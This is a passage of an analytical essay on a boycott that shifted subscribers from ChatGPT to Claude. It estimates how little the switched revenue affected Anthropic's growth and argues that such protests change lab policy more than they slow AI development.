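If all of these people bought Claude's $20 plan instead, Anthropic gained the same $48 million. In the first quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of $13.6 billion a year. If that spending was quadrupling each year, the extra money could have brought Anthropic's growth forward by at most 22 hours, or about 0.4 seconds for each person who switched. OpenAI would not have slowed by the same amount, because it still had plenty of cash to keep buying chips.

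Anthropic tightened its usage limits that spring because demand was growing faster than its computing capacity. At first, the new customers may therefore have taken some computing time from existing customers or from research. But people who switched from ChatGPT were also part of the rapid growth that Amodei later gave as a reason for needing more capacity. Most of the company's revenue, however, came from businesses.

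The campaign may have increased total spending on AI. If a tenth of the 200,000 people who cancelled stopped paying for AI altogether, 20,000 new subscribers drawn in by the publicity would be enough to replace them. McCarthy's account makes this plausible, but nobody knows how many of Claude's new customers had never paid for AI before, or how many would have subscribed anyway.

Moving $48 million from OpenAI to Anthropic also narrowed the gap between them, because Anthropic was still catching up. In some models of AI races, a narrower gap increases the danger. The organizers did not intend this, and the amount was too small to make much difference in either direction.

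The episode is better evidence that a protest can change a lab's policy than that it can slow the lab down. The departure of a small share of ChatGPT's users, along with heavy press coverage, helped get new wording into a military contract within days. A lab would slow down only if it spent less on research, and even a much larger boycott might not cause that while investors were still willing to fund it.

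A boycott of the whole industry would better test whether users can slow the race. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that the frontier labs are knowingly taking enormous risks without the public's consent, and that the boycott should last until they can make AI reliable. People who joined would take their money out of the industry instead of moving it to a rival chatbot. But by Bregman's standards such a boycott is neither narrow nor easy, and it would probably attract far fewer people than QuitGPT did.
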